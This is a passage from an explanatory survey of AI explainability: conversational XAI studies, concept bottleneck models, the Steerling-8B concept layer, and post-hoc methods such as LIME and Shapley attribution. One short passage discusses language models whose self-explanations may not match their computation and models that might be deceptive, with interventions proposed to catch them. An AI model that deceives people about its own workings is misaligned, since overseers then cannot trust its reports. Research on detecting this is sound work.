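Finally, explanations are *social*: the explainer passes on knowledge, not necessarily in words, based on what they think the recipient already believes. In Miller's example, the person eventually asks why the program did not choose "octopus", since an octopus can have eight legs too. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods. A good explainer might have guessed that the person did not know this and mentioned it earlier.

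### Two strains in the 2020 framework

Ciatto and colleagues contrast subjective interpretation with objective explanation. They reason that producing an accurate imitation of a model is a computation that does not depend on anyone's state of mind, so other people could in principle reproduce it. Yet they define explaining by its effect on I_A, which depends on A's state of mind.

The full paper softens the conflict by calling explanation "subtly objective", conceding that its effectiveness is subjective, and saying only that E "possibly" makes the object easier to interpret. *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2020), the conference version, leaves out all three qualifications. By its definition, the analyst's tree would be an explanation only if it helped somebody, so a supposedly objective activity would depend on a reader's mind.

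The conflict goes away if one separates making an account from receiving it. The analyst makes the tree and counts its disagreements with the network, and anyone with the same tree, network and applications will count two in 100. How the applicant receives the tree can change even when the tree does not, as when the applicant's value rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy can therefore be objective while success depends on the recipient, and a letter that nobody understands is then an unsuccessful explanation but still an explanation.

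Miller similarly distinguishes between the thinking that identifies and selects causes, the resulting explanation, and the social process of communicating it. Zhong also distinguishes the explainability of a result, defined as the capacity to construct an account of it for a given question and audience, from the interpretability of an explanation, defined as how well the recipient can understand it.

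Recipients still influence the explanation, because the analyst investigates the questions they ask. Zhong's solution is to hold the evidence fixed once the question and context are fixed, and to let the audience affect only which findings are included and how they are worded. The applicant and the auditor can then ask different questions, but the correct answer to a question doesn't depend on which of them asks it.

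The other difficulty is that clarity depends on subtracting values of I_A, although only their order has meaning. One could therefore replace the applicant's values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The diagram of the tree would then have a gain of 0.5 and count as clear, even though neither the applicant nor the diagram had changed.

Dropping ε and using only the order would avoid this, but it would make clarity too easy to achieve. The tree diagram would count as clear because the applicant finds it slightly easier than the network diagram, even though the applicant still cannot use it. It would be better to measure something with a unit. The bank could ask recipients ten questions about what the network would decide, before and after the explanation, and count the correct answers. This measures understanding, which is what the bank needs to know about, rather than ease.

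### Does conversation help?

If explanation is an exchange, people should understand a model better when they can ask questions about it. An early test, reported in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), seemed to confirm this. It used a system that answers typed questions about a machine learning model. A language model translates each question into a command, such as one to rank the features or change a patient's weight. The software runs the command and inserts the result into a prewritten sentence.

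In a study of TalkToModel, researchers asked 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals ten questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person used TalkToModel for half the questions and a point-and-click dashboard for the rest. Among the questions they completed, the health workers answered 91.8 percent correctly with TalkToModel and 66.1 percent with the dashboard. For the professionals, the figures were 100 and 62.5 percent. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

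These differences are large, but participants could use the tool while they answered. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, and looking up those answers took several steps. The experiment is good evidence that conversation helps people find information about a model, but it doesn't show that they understood the model better afterwards.

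The quality of the conversation also matters. *SimXAI* (2026) added a layer to TalkToModel and compared the two versions over 30 sessions. Participants gave 227 correct answers with the new version and 138 with the old one, and 80 percent preferred the new one. Both versions were conversational, so the results don't show how either would compare with a dashboard.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) looked at decisions instead of lookup questions. Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also explore the same five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, one of two scripted conversations or a chatbot running on GPT-4.

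According to the abstract, conversation improves understanding, but the paper's hypothesis test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted conversations. On the one objective measure of understanding, the chatbot group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. But that measure compared the three features participants named as most important to their own decision with the features that mattered most to the AI, so someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would have scored badly.

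The results on reliance are more worrying. The table shows how often participants kept a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

| What participants had besides the advice | Kept their correct answer | Average time in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted conversation | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted conversation about their own criteria | 26% | 45 minutes |
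| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 62 minutes |

Every form of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer, and the chatbot was significantly worse than the dashboard. The researchers suspect that exploring explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the AI, and that fluent conversation strengthened this effect. The exact percentages are uncertain because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. The researchers also added the chatbot group after registering their plan, and much better language models now exist. But the drop from 57 to 29 percent occurred with an ordinary dashboard, so a better chatbot would not remove the whole problem.

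To find out what people learn from talking to a chatbot, researchers have to remove it before testing them. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, did this with 42 people who predicted bicycle rentals. Everyone saw a model's predictions and plots of how each feature affected the predictions. One group could also ask a chatbot questions, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers had trained the model on too little data so that it would make visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds.

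| Test without help | Chatbot | Fixed page | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 0.63 |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 0.55 |
| Average error when predicting rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | 0.64 |

Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.56, but the chatbot made no significant difference on any measure. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this. That seems too confident, since a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed with about 20 people in each group. Participants also made little use of the chatbot, and the model's plots may have been clear enough without it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses a similar design for conversations meant to correct misreadings. Participants talk to the system about two sample applicants and later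 answer questions without it.

People may like chatbots partly for their plain language. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts about AI models with and without a short text written by a language model. They could not ask the language model questions. The text raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.32 to 0.38 points, depending on which of seven scenarios the researchers left out of the analysis. Ratings rose most among people who gave low ratings without the text, though they also had the most room to improve. The experiment measured how well people felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

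Conversation and dashboards may also suit different purposes. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds a chatbot and a dashboard that used the same heart disease model and explanation methods. Participants found the chatbot easier to start with and better at keeping to one patient. The dashboard let them see a single prediction and the model's general behaviour side by side. All three interviewees wanted both in one tool. Five participants are too few to show which form works better, but their comments suggest that the applicant might prefer a chatbot and the auditor a dashboard.

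This chatbot separates producing an explanation from helping the user obtain it. Its language model only chooses which analysis to run, and a prewritten template presents the result to the user. Because the language model never receives the result, it cannot misreport it, though it can still misinterpret the user's question.

### Language models that teach people about themselves

In all these experiments, people learned about a separate model that made predictions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach people about itself. Over several turns, the model would take the initiative and build up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user would form a better picture of the model. The paper compares the model to a teacher who measures success by how much the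 student learns.

One of Kim and colleagues' hypothetical examples is a chess program that has discovered ideas unknown to human players. In conversation, it might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. In Ciatto and colleagues' protocol, recipients have to notice their own confusion before they can raise it. A model that looked for misunderstandings could help people who don't know they have any, but Kim and colleagues report no experiment that tests this.

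The proposal also makes explanations harder to study. The user's replies determine what the model says next, so two people who begin with the same question may receive quite different explanations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that this makes an explanation hard to reproduce or to compare with another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest replacing some human participants with language models and measuring practical results, such as whether developers find faults faster.

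They also consider the objection that a conversation, unlike a chart or a list of rules, leaves nothing for other people to examine. They reply that the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. Other people could then check the summary's claims one by one, even if they could not repeat the conversation. They would still have to test the user to find out what the user had learned.

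All of this relies on the model's cooperation, and even a cooperative model's explanation may not match its computation. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high or the model might be deceptive. They think conversation could still help if researchers altered parts of the model while it was explaining itself, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with the researchers' changes.

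## Interpretable systems, built to be read directly

A bank that doesn't want to rely on explanations of its model, including explanations the model generates, can use a model that people can read. Two invented lending models show why a model's type isn't enough to tell whether people can read it, though many people assume that rules and decision trees are readable and neural networks are not.

One is a policy with three rules, which a loan officer applies in order:

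1. Refuse anyone with missed payments.
2. Refuse anyone whose oldest account is less than a year old.
3. Accept everyone else.

The other is a decision tree with 10,000 leaves, the end points at which it accepts or refuses an applicant. Each question has two possible answers, so the tree contains 9,999 questions.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which concern the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

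A model has *simulatability* if a person can take an input and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The loan officer can do this with the policy in seconds. If the tree is balanced, a decision takes at most 14 questions, because 14 two-way questions can separate up to 16,384 cases, so the officer can trace one refusal in a few minutes. But an auditor who wants to understand the whole tree has to read 10,000 paths and remember them well enough to compare them. The reading alone would take 83 hours at half a minute per path. Lipton suggests measuring simulatability either by the size of the model or by the work needed for one prediction, and the tree does well only on the second measure.

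*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The tree can pass this test despite its size, as long as each question is about something familiar, such as missed payments. The policy would fail it if the bank replaced a rule with "refuse anyone whose vendor index exceeds 0.7" and nobody at the bank knew what the index measured.

Readers can misinterpret a model even when its parts are familiar. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. A reader who took that coefficient for the effect of the vaccine could wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

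*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data not yet collected. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee. Suppose a program picks the policy's two grounds for refusal from twenty yes-or-no features. There are 40 possible grounds and 780 pairs, so the program can try every pair and keep the best. Programs that grow large trees usually choose one question at a time without going back, so each step is simple but a better tree of the same size may exist. Algorithmic transparency matters to a bank that retrains its model every month, but it doesn't help a refused applicant.

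Ciatto and colleagues illustrate each kind of transparency with a family of models, such as linear models for simulatability and decision trees for decomposability. These illustrations work only when the models are small. Lipton denies that any of these families is intrinsically interpretable, and thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

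### Designing for a reader

In the notation of Ciatto and colleagues, the designer of an interpretable system needs a model M with a representation R = r(M, X) for which I_A(R) is close to 1. Here A is the intended reader and X is the full set of inputs. The model also has to predict well, so the problem is to

minimise error(M), subject to I_A(R) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. No computer can solve this as it stands, because nobody can measure I_A. Designers therefore restrict properties that a program can count or check, and hope that the result is easy for A to read.

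One such property is the number of rules. Ciatto and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin links interpretability to sparsity, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A training program can minimise error(M) + λ × (number of rules), where λ is the penalty for each rule. Suppose the three-rule policy is wrong about 12 percent of past applicants and a ten-rule policy about 9 percent. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.15 and 0.19, so the program picks the three-rule policy. Lowering λ to 0.001 changes the totals to 0.123 and 0.1, so it picks the ten-rule policy instead.

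Another common restriction is that features may only add to or subtract from the score separately. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the general form:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i)

Each f_i depends on one feature, so a reader can look at its curve by itself. The bank's network doesn't have this form, because the effect of income depends on missed payments. The closest additive model, by squared error, starts at 0.675, adds 0.05 for a high income and subtracts 0.35 for missed payments.

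| Income | Missed payments | Network | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| High | None | 0.8 | 0.725 |
| Average | Some | 0.4 | 0.325 |
| High | Some | 0.3 | 0.375 |

With the same threshold of 0.5, the additive model makes the same four decisions as the network. But a high income slightly helps the refused applicant in the additive model, whereas in the network it hurts. If the bank uses the additive model, this is how income affects the applicant's result.

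The designer can also allow terms for pairs of features. One such model reproduces the network's four scores exactly. It starts at 0.6, adds 0.2 for a high income, subtracts 0.2 for missed payments and subtracts another 0.3 when both apply. This model is still easy to read, but twenty features have 190 pairs, and a model that used all of them would be hard to read.

A designer may also require *monotonic* effects, for example that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. A reader can then rule out some explanations without looking at any numbers. The additive model meets this requirement, but the model with the pair term doesn't. If high earners with missed payments do default more often, the requirement will make the model somewhat less accurate.

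Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. The pattern helped predict deaths in the old data, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have given asthma patients less treatment. A rule that asthma can never lower the predicted risk would have prevented this, which may justify losing some accuracy on the old data.

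### Does readability cost accuracy?

Ciatto and colleagues reproduce a common chart in which neural networks predict best and are hardest to interpret, while simple linear models are at the other end. They conclude that people can rarely accept worse performance in exchange for interpretability. Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that on structured data, such as a table of loan applications whose columns already mean something, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. She therefore wanted people to use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She also objected that the chart is only informal because nobody has a way to measure interpretability.

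Her claim is plausible because many models with very different structures often perform equally well on the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Semenova and colleagues showing this. The more such models there are, the more likely one of them is simple, though nothing guarantees it.

A comparison is fair only if the readable model's inputs are readable too. The policy "refuse anyone the network scores below 0.5" has one rule and matches the network on every applicant, but its input, the network's score, is still opaque. Lipton's decomposability requirement excludes this policy, as well as less obvious cases in which engineers combine many columns into a feature that nobody can interpret.

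Another reply is that the bank can keep its accurate network and study it afterwards. Lipton counts this as an advantage of post-hoc methods, but nobody can then follow how the network itself works.

Recent evidence is mixed. The loan-default scorecards of Lumadjeng and colleagues fit Rudin's view, since the short forms could keep much of their predictive performance. However, Gao and colleagues conclude that linear and additive models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. They also discuss Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which place a learned curve that people can plot on every connection. They cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues, who report that these networks often need more computation, train less stably and perform worse than ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows.

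Rudin's argument is strongest for the kind of data that banks have, and much weaker for text and images. A bank can check whether it holds for its own data by training a readable model and an unreadable one on the same past applications, testing both on other applications, and deciding whether any difference in performance justifies using the unreadable one.

### Concept bottlenecks

Where the input has no meaningful columns, a designer can make the model produce some. A *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first turns the input x into values c for named concepts. It then computes the output y from those values alone:

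x → c → y

Suppose the bank wants to assess applicants from their bank statements. A neural network reads an applicant's statements and assigns the applicant a value between 0 and 1 for each of three concepts. The applicant's score is a weighted sum of these values.

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Steady income | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
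| Low debt | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The score is 0.3, so the bank refuses the loan. If the analyst discovers that the missed payments were the bank's mistake, she can change the value for paying on time to 0.9. The score then rises to 0.78, and the applicant gets the loan.

To train such a model, the bank needs old applications that someone has labelled with both the concepts and the outcome. Training reduces two errors, one in the concept values and one in the final prediction. The network that reads the statements can be as large and opaque as any other. The analyst can see exactly how a value of 0.1 for paying on time affected the score, but not how the network arrived at 0.1.

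The bottleneck loses any useful information the concepts don't cover, so accuracy often falls, as Gao and colleagues note. *Hybrid* versions add a side channel z and compute y = f(c, z). This recovers some accuracy, but the three contributions in the table would no longer add up to the whole score.

Unnamed information can get through even without a side channel, which is called *leakage*. Suppose people in one postcode default more often and none of the three concepts captures this. If the bank trains the whole model together, the network can reduce its prediction error by giving people from that postcode lower values for steady income. Two applicants with identical incomes, and a value of 0.5 for both other concepts, can then get different results. The applicant from outside the postcode gets 0.9 for steady income and a score of 0.54, while the one from inside gets 0.6 and a score of 0.48.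 The bank accepts the first and refuses the second, apparently because of an unsteady income.

In this example, raising the value from 0.6 to 0.9 would reverse the refusal, so the arithmetic is correct and only the name is wrong. Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction with a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender.

One remedy is to train the two stages separately, using the labelled concept values to train the weighted sum. The prediction error then cannot distort the network's values. But the weighted sum is not trained on the network's mistakes, so its predictions may be poor when the network gets a concept wrong.

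### Readable parts on the computation path

An April 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues gives a test for whether interpretability is built into a model or comes from a tool applied afterwards. The readable parts must be used to compute the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. The concept values pass because the analyst reversed a refusal by changing one of them. A letter to the applicant fails because the bank can rewrite it without affecting the score, and a small tree that imitates the network fails for the same reason.

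The test depends on where the readable parts are, not on whether anyone can read them. Every question in the 10,000-leaf tree lies on a path to a decision, but the auditor still can't follow the whole tree. The test also sets no minimum for how much the readable parts contribute. Gao and colleagues count hybrid bottlenecks as built-in designs that trade some of the match between explanation and computation for capability. By that standard, a model could pass with concepts that account for 1 percent of its output.

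Madsen and colleagues deal with this by adding a coverage condition. The variables an explanation refers to must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the designer must report the rest.

### Steerling-8B

The largest model in this group is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs presented in August 2026. Like other language models, it produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, 32 layers of computation produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Most language models pass h straight to an output layer, which scores every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

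h = k̂ + û + ε

The part k̂ comes from 33,732 named concepts. Each has its own learned direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the model multiplies that direction by a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. The part û works the same way for 101,196 concepts that the model developed during training and that have no names. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts leave out. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

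score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the output layer's numbers for that token. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues say, because ε is defined as h minus the other two parts. It would therefore be exact however bad the concepts were. The definition also affects the computation-path test. If someone changes a concept's value at this layer and the program recalculates ε, the change in ε cancels the change in the concept. The change reaches the output only if ε stays fixed.

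On average, concepts account for 0.876 of the total size of the three contributions in the basic model, and for 0.893 in the version trained to follow instructions. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. For example, if named concepts, unnamed concepts and the third part contributed 2, 5 and 1 to a token's score, the measure would be 0.875 and the named share would be a quarter. With contributions of 6, 1 and 1, the measure would still be 0.875, but the named share would be three quarters.

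The remainder is hard to remove without losing accuracy. In a smaller test model, removing ε made the concept share 100 percent by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guide Labs kept the remainder. The test result is some of the most direct evidence of how much accuracy a language model loses when it is made fully readable, and even here most of the concepts had no names.

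#### Do the names mean anything?

Guide Labs generated the concept names automatically. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped similar tags, and the language model named the groups. To test whether people recognised the concepts, the researchers showed nine people lists of words unusually common in passages about each of 100 concepts. In 55 percent of the responses, people thought the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they found the words incoherent.

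Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The language model is evidently good at naming word lists, but the study tested only 34 concepts, or 0.1 percent of the library. It also compared the names with words from the passages, not with what the trained model computes, so a concept with an excellent name could still have leakage.

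Another language model compared a sample of the trained model's concept names with the tokens that each concept promotes most. The average match was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. This is encouraging, but the comparison wouldn't detect a "steady income" concept that promoted all the right words and also responded to postcodes.

#### Scale and performance

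Madsen and colleagues also trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer changes the rate at which models improve with more computation by a small, fixed amount, so its disadvantage does not grow with scale. All four interpretability measures improved with more computation, including the match between names and tokens.

The extrapolation is long, however. The largest computing budget among the small models with a concept layer was about 31 times the smallest, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times more than the largest. Its prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 implied by the trend from the small models. Training the model to follow instructions also worsened one measure of interpretability, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

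The benchmark results compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size whose training used about 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| Instruction-following, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

The claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of its peers is fair for the basic version, which is 11 percent below their average. The instruction-following version is 26 percent below. Neither gap shows how much the concept layer itself affects performance, because the other models were trained on different data and for longer. Guide Labs also traced some weak results to its own training choices, such as hiding too much of the text from the model late in training. A cleaner comparison would need a second eight-billion-parameter model with the same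 training and no concept layer.

#### What a reader can follow

Someone who asks why Steerling-8B wrote a particular passage can get a ranked list of concepts, with the exact amount each one added to the scores of the chosen tokens. The reader can understand the named entries as far as their names describe them, but the unnamed entries and the remainder are only numbers.

The 32 layers before the split determine whether a concept is present, and they are as opaque as those of any other language model. If the bank used Steerling-8B to write about a loan, an analyst might learn that a concept such as "credit risk" had made the word "refuse" more likely, but not what in the application had activated that concept. The model can also estimate how much each word of the input mattered, but this gives the analyst a number for each word without showing the intermediate steps.

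Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that people can understand the entire model. By Lipton's standards, nobody could simulate Steerling-8B, and only its last step is partly decomposable. The model lets readers interpret how active concepts affect the next token, but is opaque in almost every other respect.

### A testable criterion for the whole model

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) sets a much more demanding standard. The paper calls it a criterion for "inherent explainability", but it is a test for interpretable systems because it concerns whether people can account for a model's own mechanism.

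The tester draws the model as a graph, with a node for each input or operation and links showing where the results go. The tester then gives each part of the graph an *annotation*, which is a claim about what the part does, with evidence for the claim. The evidence can be a mathematical proof or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing the effect, as long as the intended audience accepts it. Further annotations describe how the parts combine, until one of them covers the whole model from inputs to outputs. The model passes if every node (*structural coverage*) and every combination (*compositional coverage*) has an annotation.

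For the additive lending model, the annotations would be that a high income adds 0.05, that missed payments subtract 0.35, and that the model adds both effects to a starting value of 0.675. A regression with 10,000 features is harder to explain, even though each feature is easy to annotate. It is true that the model adds all 10,000 effects together, but this doesn't give the audience a useful picture of the model. Merry and colleagues think such a model is explainable in practice only if its features fall into meaningful groups.

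They are more lenient with decision trees. They annotate each path and combine the paths by stating that exactly one applies to any input. For the tree with 10,000 leaves, that statement is as uninformative as the one about the regression. If the regression fails because it lacks a useful overall picture, the tree should fail too.

A small neural network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 links, which form about 10^101 possible subsets. Merry and colleagues conclude that nobody could search them all for meaningful parts. But a regression with 336 features has just as many links and subsets, and nobody needs to search those because each feature is an obvious part. The network is difficult because it has no such obvious parts. Someone might still find a good way to divide it, and Merry and colleagues say their criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it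 doesn't prove that a model is unreadable.

Steerling-8B is far from meeting Merry and colleagues' criterion, because its concept layer provides annotations for the final step but not for the layers before it. The researchers demonstrate the criterion on a far smaller model, PREDICT, a formula that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors and three interactions between them. They wrote 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups such as demographics and treatment, and one for the whole formula. In the annotation for age, for example, they claim that each additional year raises the risk by about 7 to 8 percent, and support this with the formula's coefficient.

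Generative AI tools drafted the annotations, and the researchers checked them by hand against the original publications, which is reasonable evidence that the annotations are accurate. There is much less evidence that people understand them. Merry and colleagues intended them for researchers who already work with predictive models, and suggest that readers help confirm the case study by accepting it. A stronger test would be to hide the calculated risks and ask doctors to estimate them from the annotations, as a colleague could do with the bank's score column.

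## Post-hoc interpretable systems, analysed after training

A bank that keeps its neural network can still learn a lot about it by running a further analysis on the trained network, without changing its parameters. If the result is useful to a reader, the system is post-hoc interpretable. Zhong also defines post-hoc interpretability by this extra step, but doesn't count running the analysis as interpretation. For example, a program that divides a score among twenty features produces evidence, but someone still has to work out what the numbers mean.

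Post-hoc methods can often be used on readable models as well as opaque ones, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, notes. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) gives decision trees as an example. These methods can help because an explanation read directly from a tree may include irrelevant conditions. Suppose a tree splits on income first and then, on both branches, anyone with missed payments is refused. The path for a refused applicant with a high income is "high income, missed payments, refuse", although income made no difference. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off such models can contain any amount of redundancy, and that a program should compute explanations without unnecessary conditions.

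Most post-hoc methods do one of four things.

| Analysis | What the analyst does | Possible result for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Fits a simpler model to the network's outputs | A one-rule tree that refuses anyone with missed payments |
| Attribution | Divides the score among the features, relative to a reference case | Missed payments: −0.35 |
| Counterfactual search | Looks for a changed application that the network accepts | The same application without missed payments |
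| Activation analysis | Studies the numbers that units inside the network produce | A pattern that appears mainly for applicants with missed payments |

Fitting a surrogate, computing attributions and searching for a counterfactual require only running the network, though some versions also use its internals to save time. Activation analysis always requires access to the internals, which a vendor may refuse.

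### Surrogates and LIME

The one-rule tree that matched the network on 98 of 100 similar applications was a surrogate. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a popular program that builds a surrogate around a single case:

1. It describes the application in terms that people can read.
2. It makes many altered copies of the application.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the scores.
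4. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. It fits a linear model with few features to the weighted scores.
6. It reports the coefficients of that model as the local importance of each feature.

Step 4 requires choosing how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less similar to the original, and this choice can change the result. If only income and missed payments vary, the refused application has four versions, including the original. If the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one change has a weight of w, and the copy with both changes has a weight of w², then the fitted coefficients are (−0.1 + 0.2w)/(1 + w) for a high income and (−0.5 − 0.2w)/(1 + w) for missed payments.

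| w | High income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.44 |

When w is 1, all four versions count equally, the surrogate matches the closest additive model, and a high income seems to help. When w is 0.25, the applicant's immediate neighbours dominate and a high income seems to hurt, as it does for this applicant. The arithmetic is right in every row, but the rows describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, and someone who sees only the coefficients cannot tell which size the analyst chose.

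With twenty features there are too many possible copies to try, so LIME draws a random sample, and two runs on the same application can give different coefficients.

### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution divides the exact difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features, whereas a surrogate only approximates the score. The method comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games with several players, and SHAP is the best-known version for machine learning. The analyst starts with a reference application, replaces its values one at a time with the applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order of replacement, so each feature's attribution is its average change over all possible orders.

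Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. With d features, the attribution of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

The reference is someone with an average income and no missed payments, who scores 0.6. Two features can be ordered in only two ways.

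| Order | Change from income | Change from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.6 → 0.8 (+0.20) | 0.8 → 0.3 (−0.50) |
| Missed payments first | 0.4 → 0.3 (−0.10) | 0.6 → 0.4 (−0.20) |
| Average | +0.05 | −0.35 |

The attributions add up to −0.30, which is 0.3 − 0.6.

The reference can instead be the applicant's neighbour, who has an average income, the same missed payments and a score of 0.4. Replacing the neighbour's missed payments with the applicant's changes nothing, so missed payments get 0. Replacing the income lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.3 in either order, so income gets −0.10. The total is −0.10, or 0.3 − 0.4.

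Both calculations are correct. One explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with an average income and a clean record, and the other why the applicant scored lower than the neighbour. An attribution without its reference is therefore incomplete. A bank that wanted to hide that it penalises high earners could choose the reference that gives income a positive number.

A reader who knows the reference can still misread the numbers. The +0.05 is the average of the effect of a high income on someone with a clean record (+0.20) and on someone with missed payments (−0.10). Only the −0.10 applies to the refused applicant, who would be wrong to read +0.05 as "my high income helped me".

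Analysts usually compare the applicant with many people at once. If the four kinds of applicant in the table are equally common, their average score is 0.525. Averaging the attributions over all four references gives −0.0125 for income and −0.2125 for missed payments, so the sign for income changes again.

The analyst must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common answers. The *interventional* method replaces the absent feature's value with values from the reference group, regardless of the applicant's other features. This can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. The *conditional* method averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. This avoids unrealistic applicants, but it can give a feature credit just because it is correlated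 with another feature that the network uses. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which income and missed payments probably aren't.

Exact calculation also requires a lot of computation. Twenty features have 2^20 (1,048,576) subsets, and the network has to score each of them for every reference. Most software therefore estimates the result from a sample or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

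### Searching for a counterfactual

An alternative to dividing up the score is to look for a changed application that would have passed. Formally, if c(x) is the decision on application x, the analyst looks for the smallest change v for which c(x + v) differs from c(x).

Two of the other three applications in the table pass. Removing the missed payments gives a score of 0.8, and also lowering the income to average gives 0.6. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call any case with a different decision a *weak* counterfactual, and the closest such case a *strong* one. The application with both changes is only a weak counterfactual. Telling the applicant that the loan would have been approved with no missed payments and a lower income would be true but absurd.

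To define the "closest" counterfactual, somebody has to decide how much income is equivalent to one missed payment. The table also holds eighteen of the twenty features fixed, and a search over all twenty might find a smaller change, perhaps to an older account. Since checking every possibility is rarely practical, programs use shortcuts. Günther and colleagues point out that these produce weak counterfactuals, which are not guaranteed to be the closest.

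### Looking inside a language model

*Mechanistic interpretability* studies how the parts of a trained network together produce its output. Some researchers treat it as a category of its own because it examines the model's internal workings. Günther and colleagues list it alongside interpretable models and post-hoc explanation, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* separates attempts to understand how a model works from attempts to make its decisions understandable to users.

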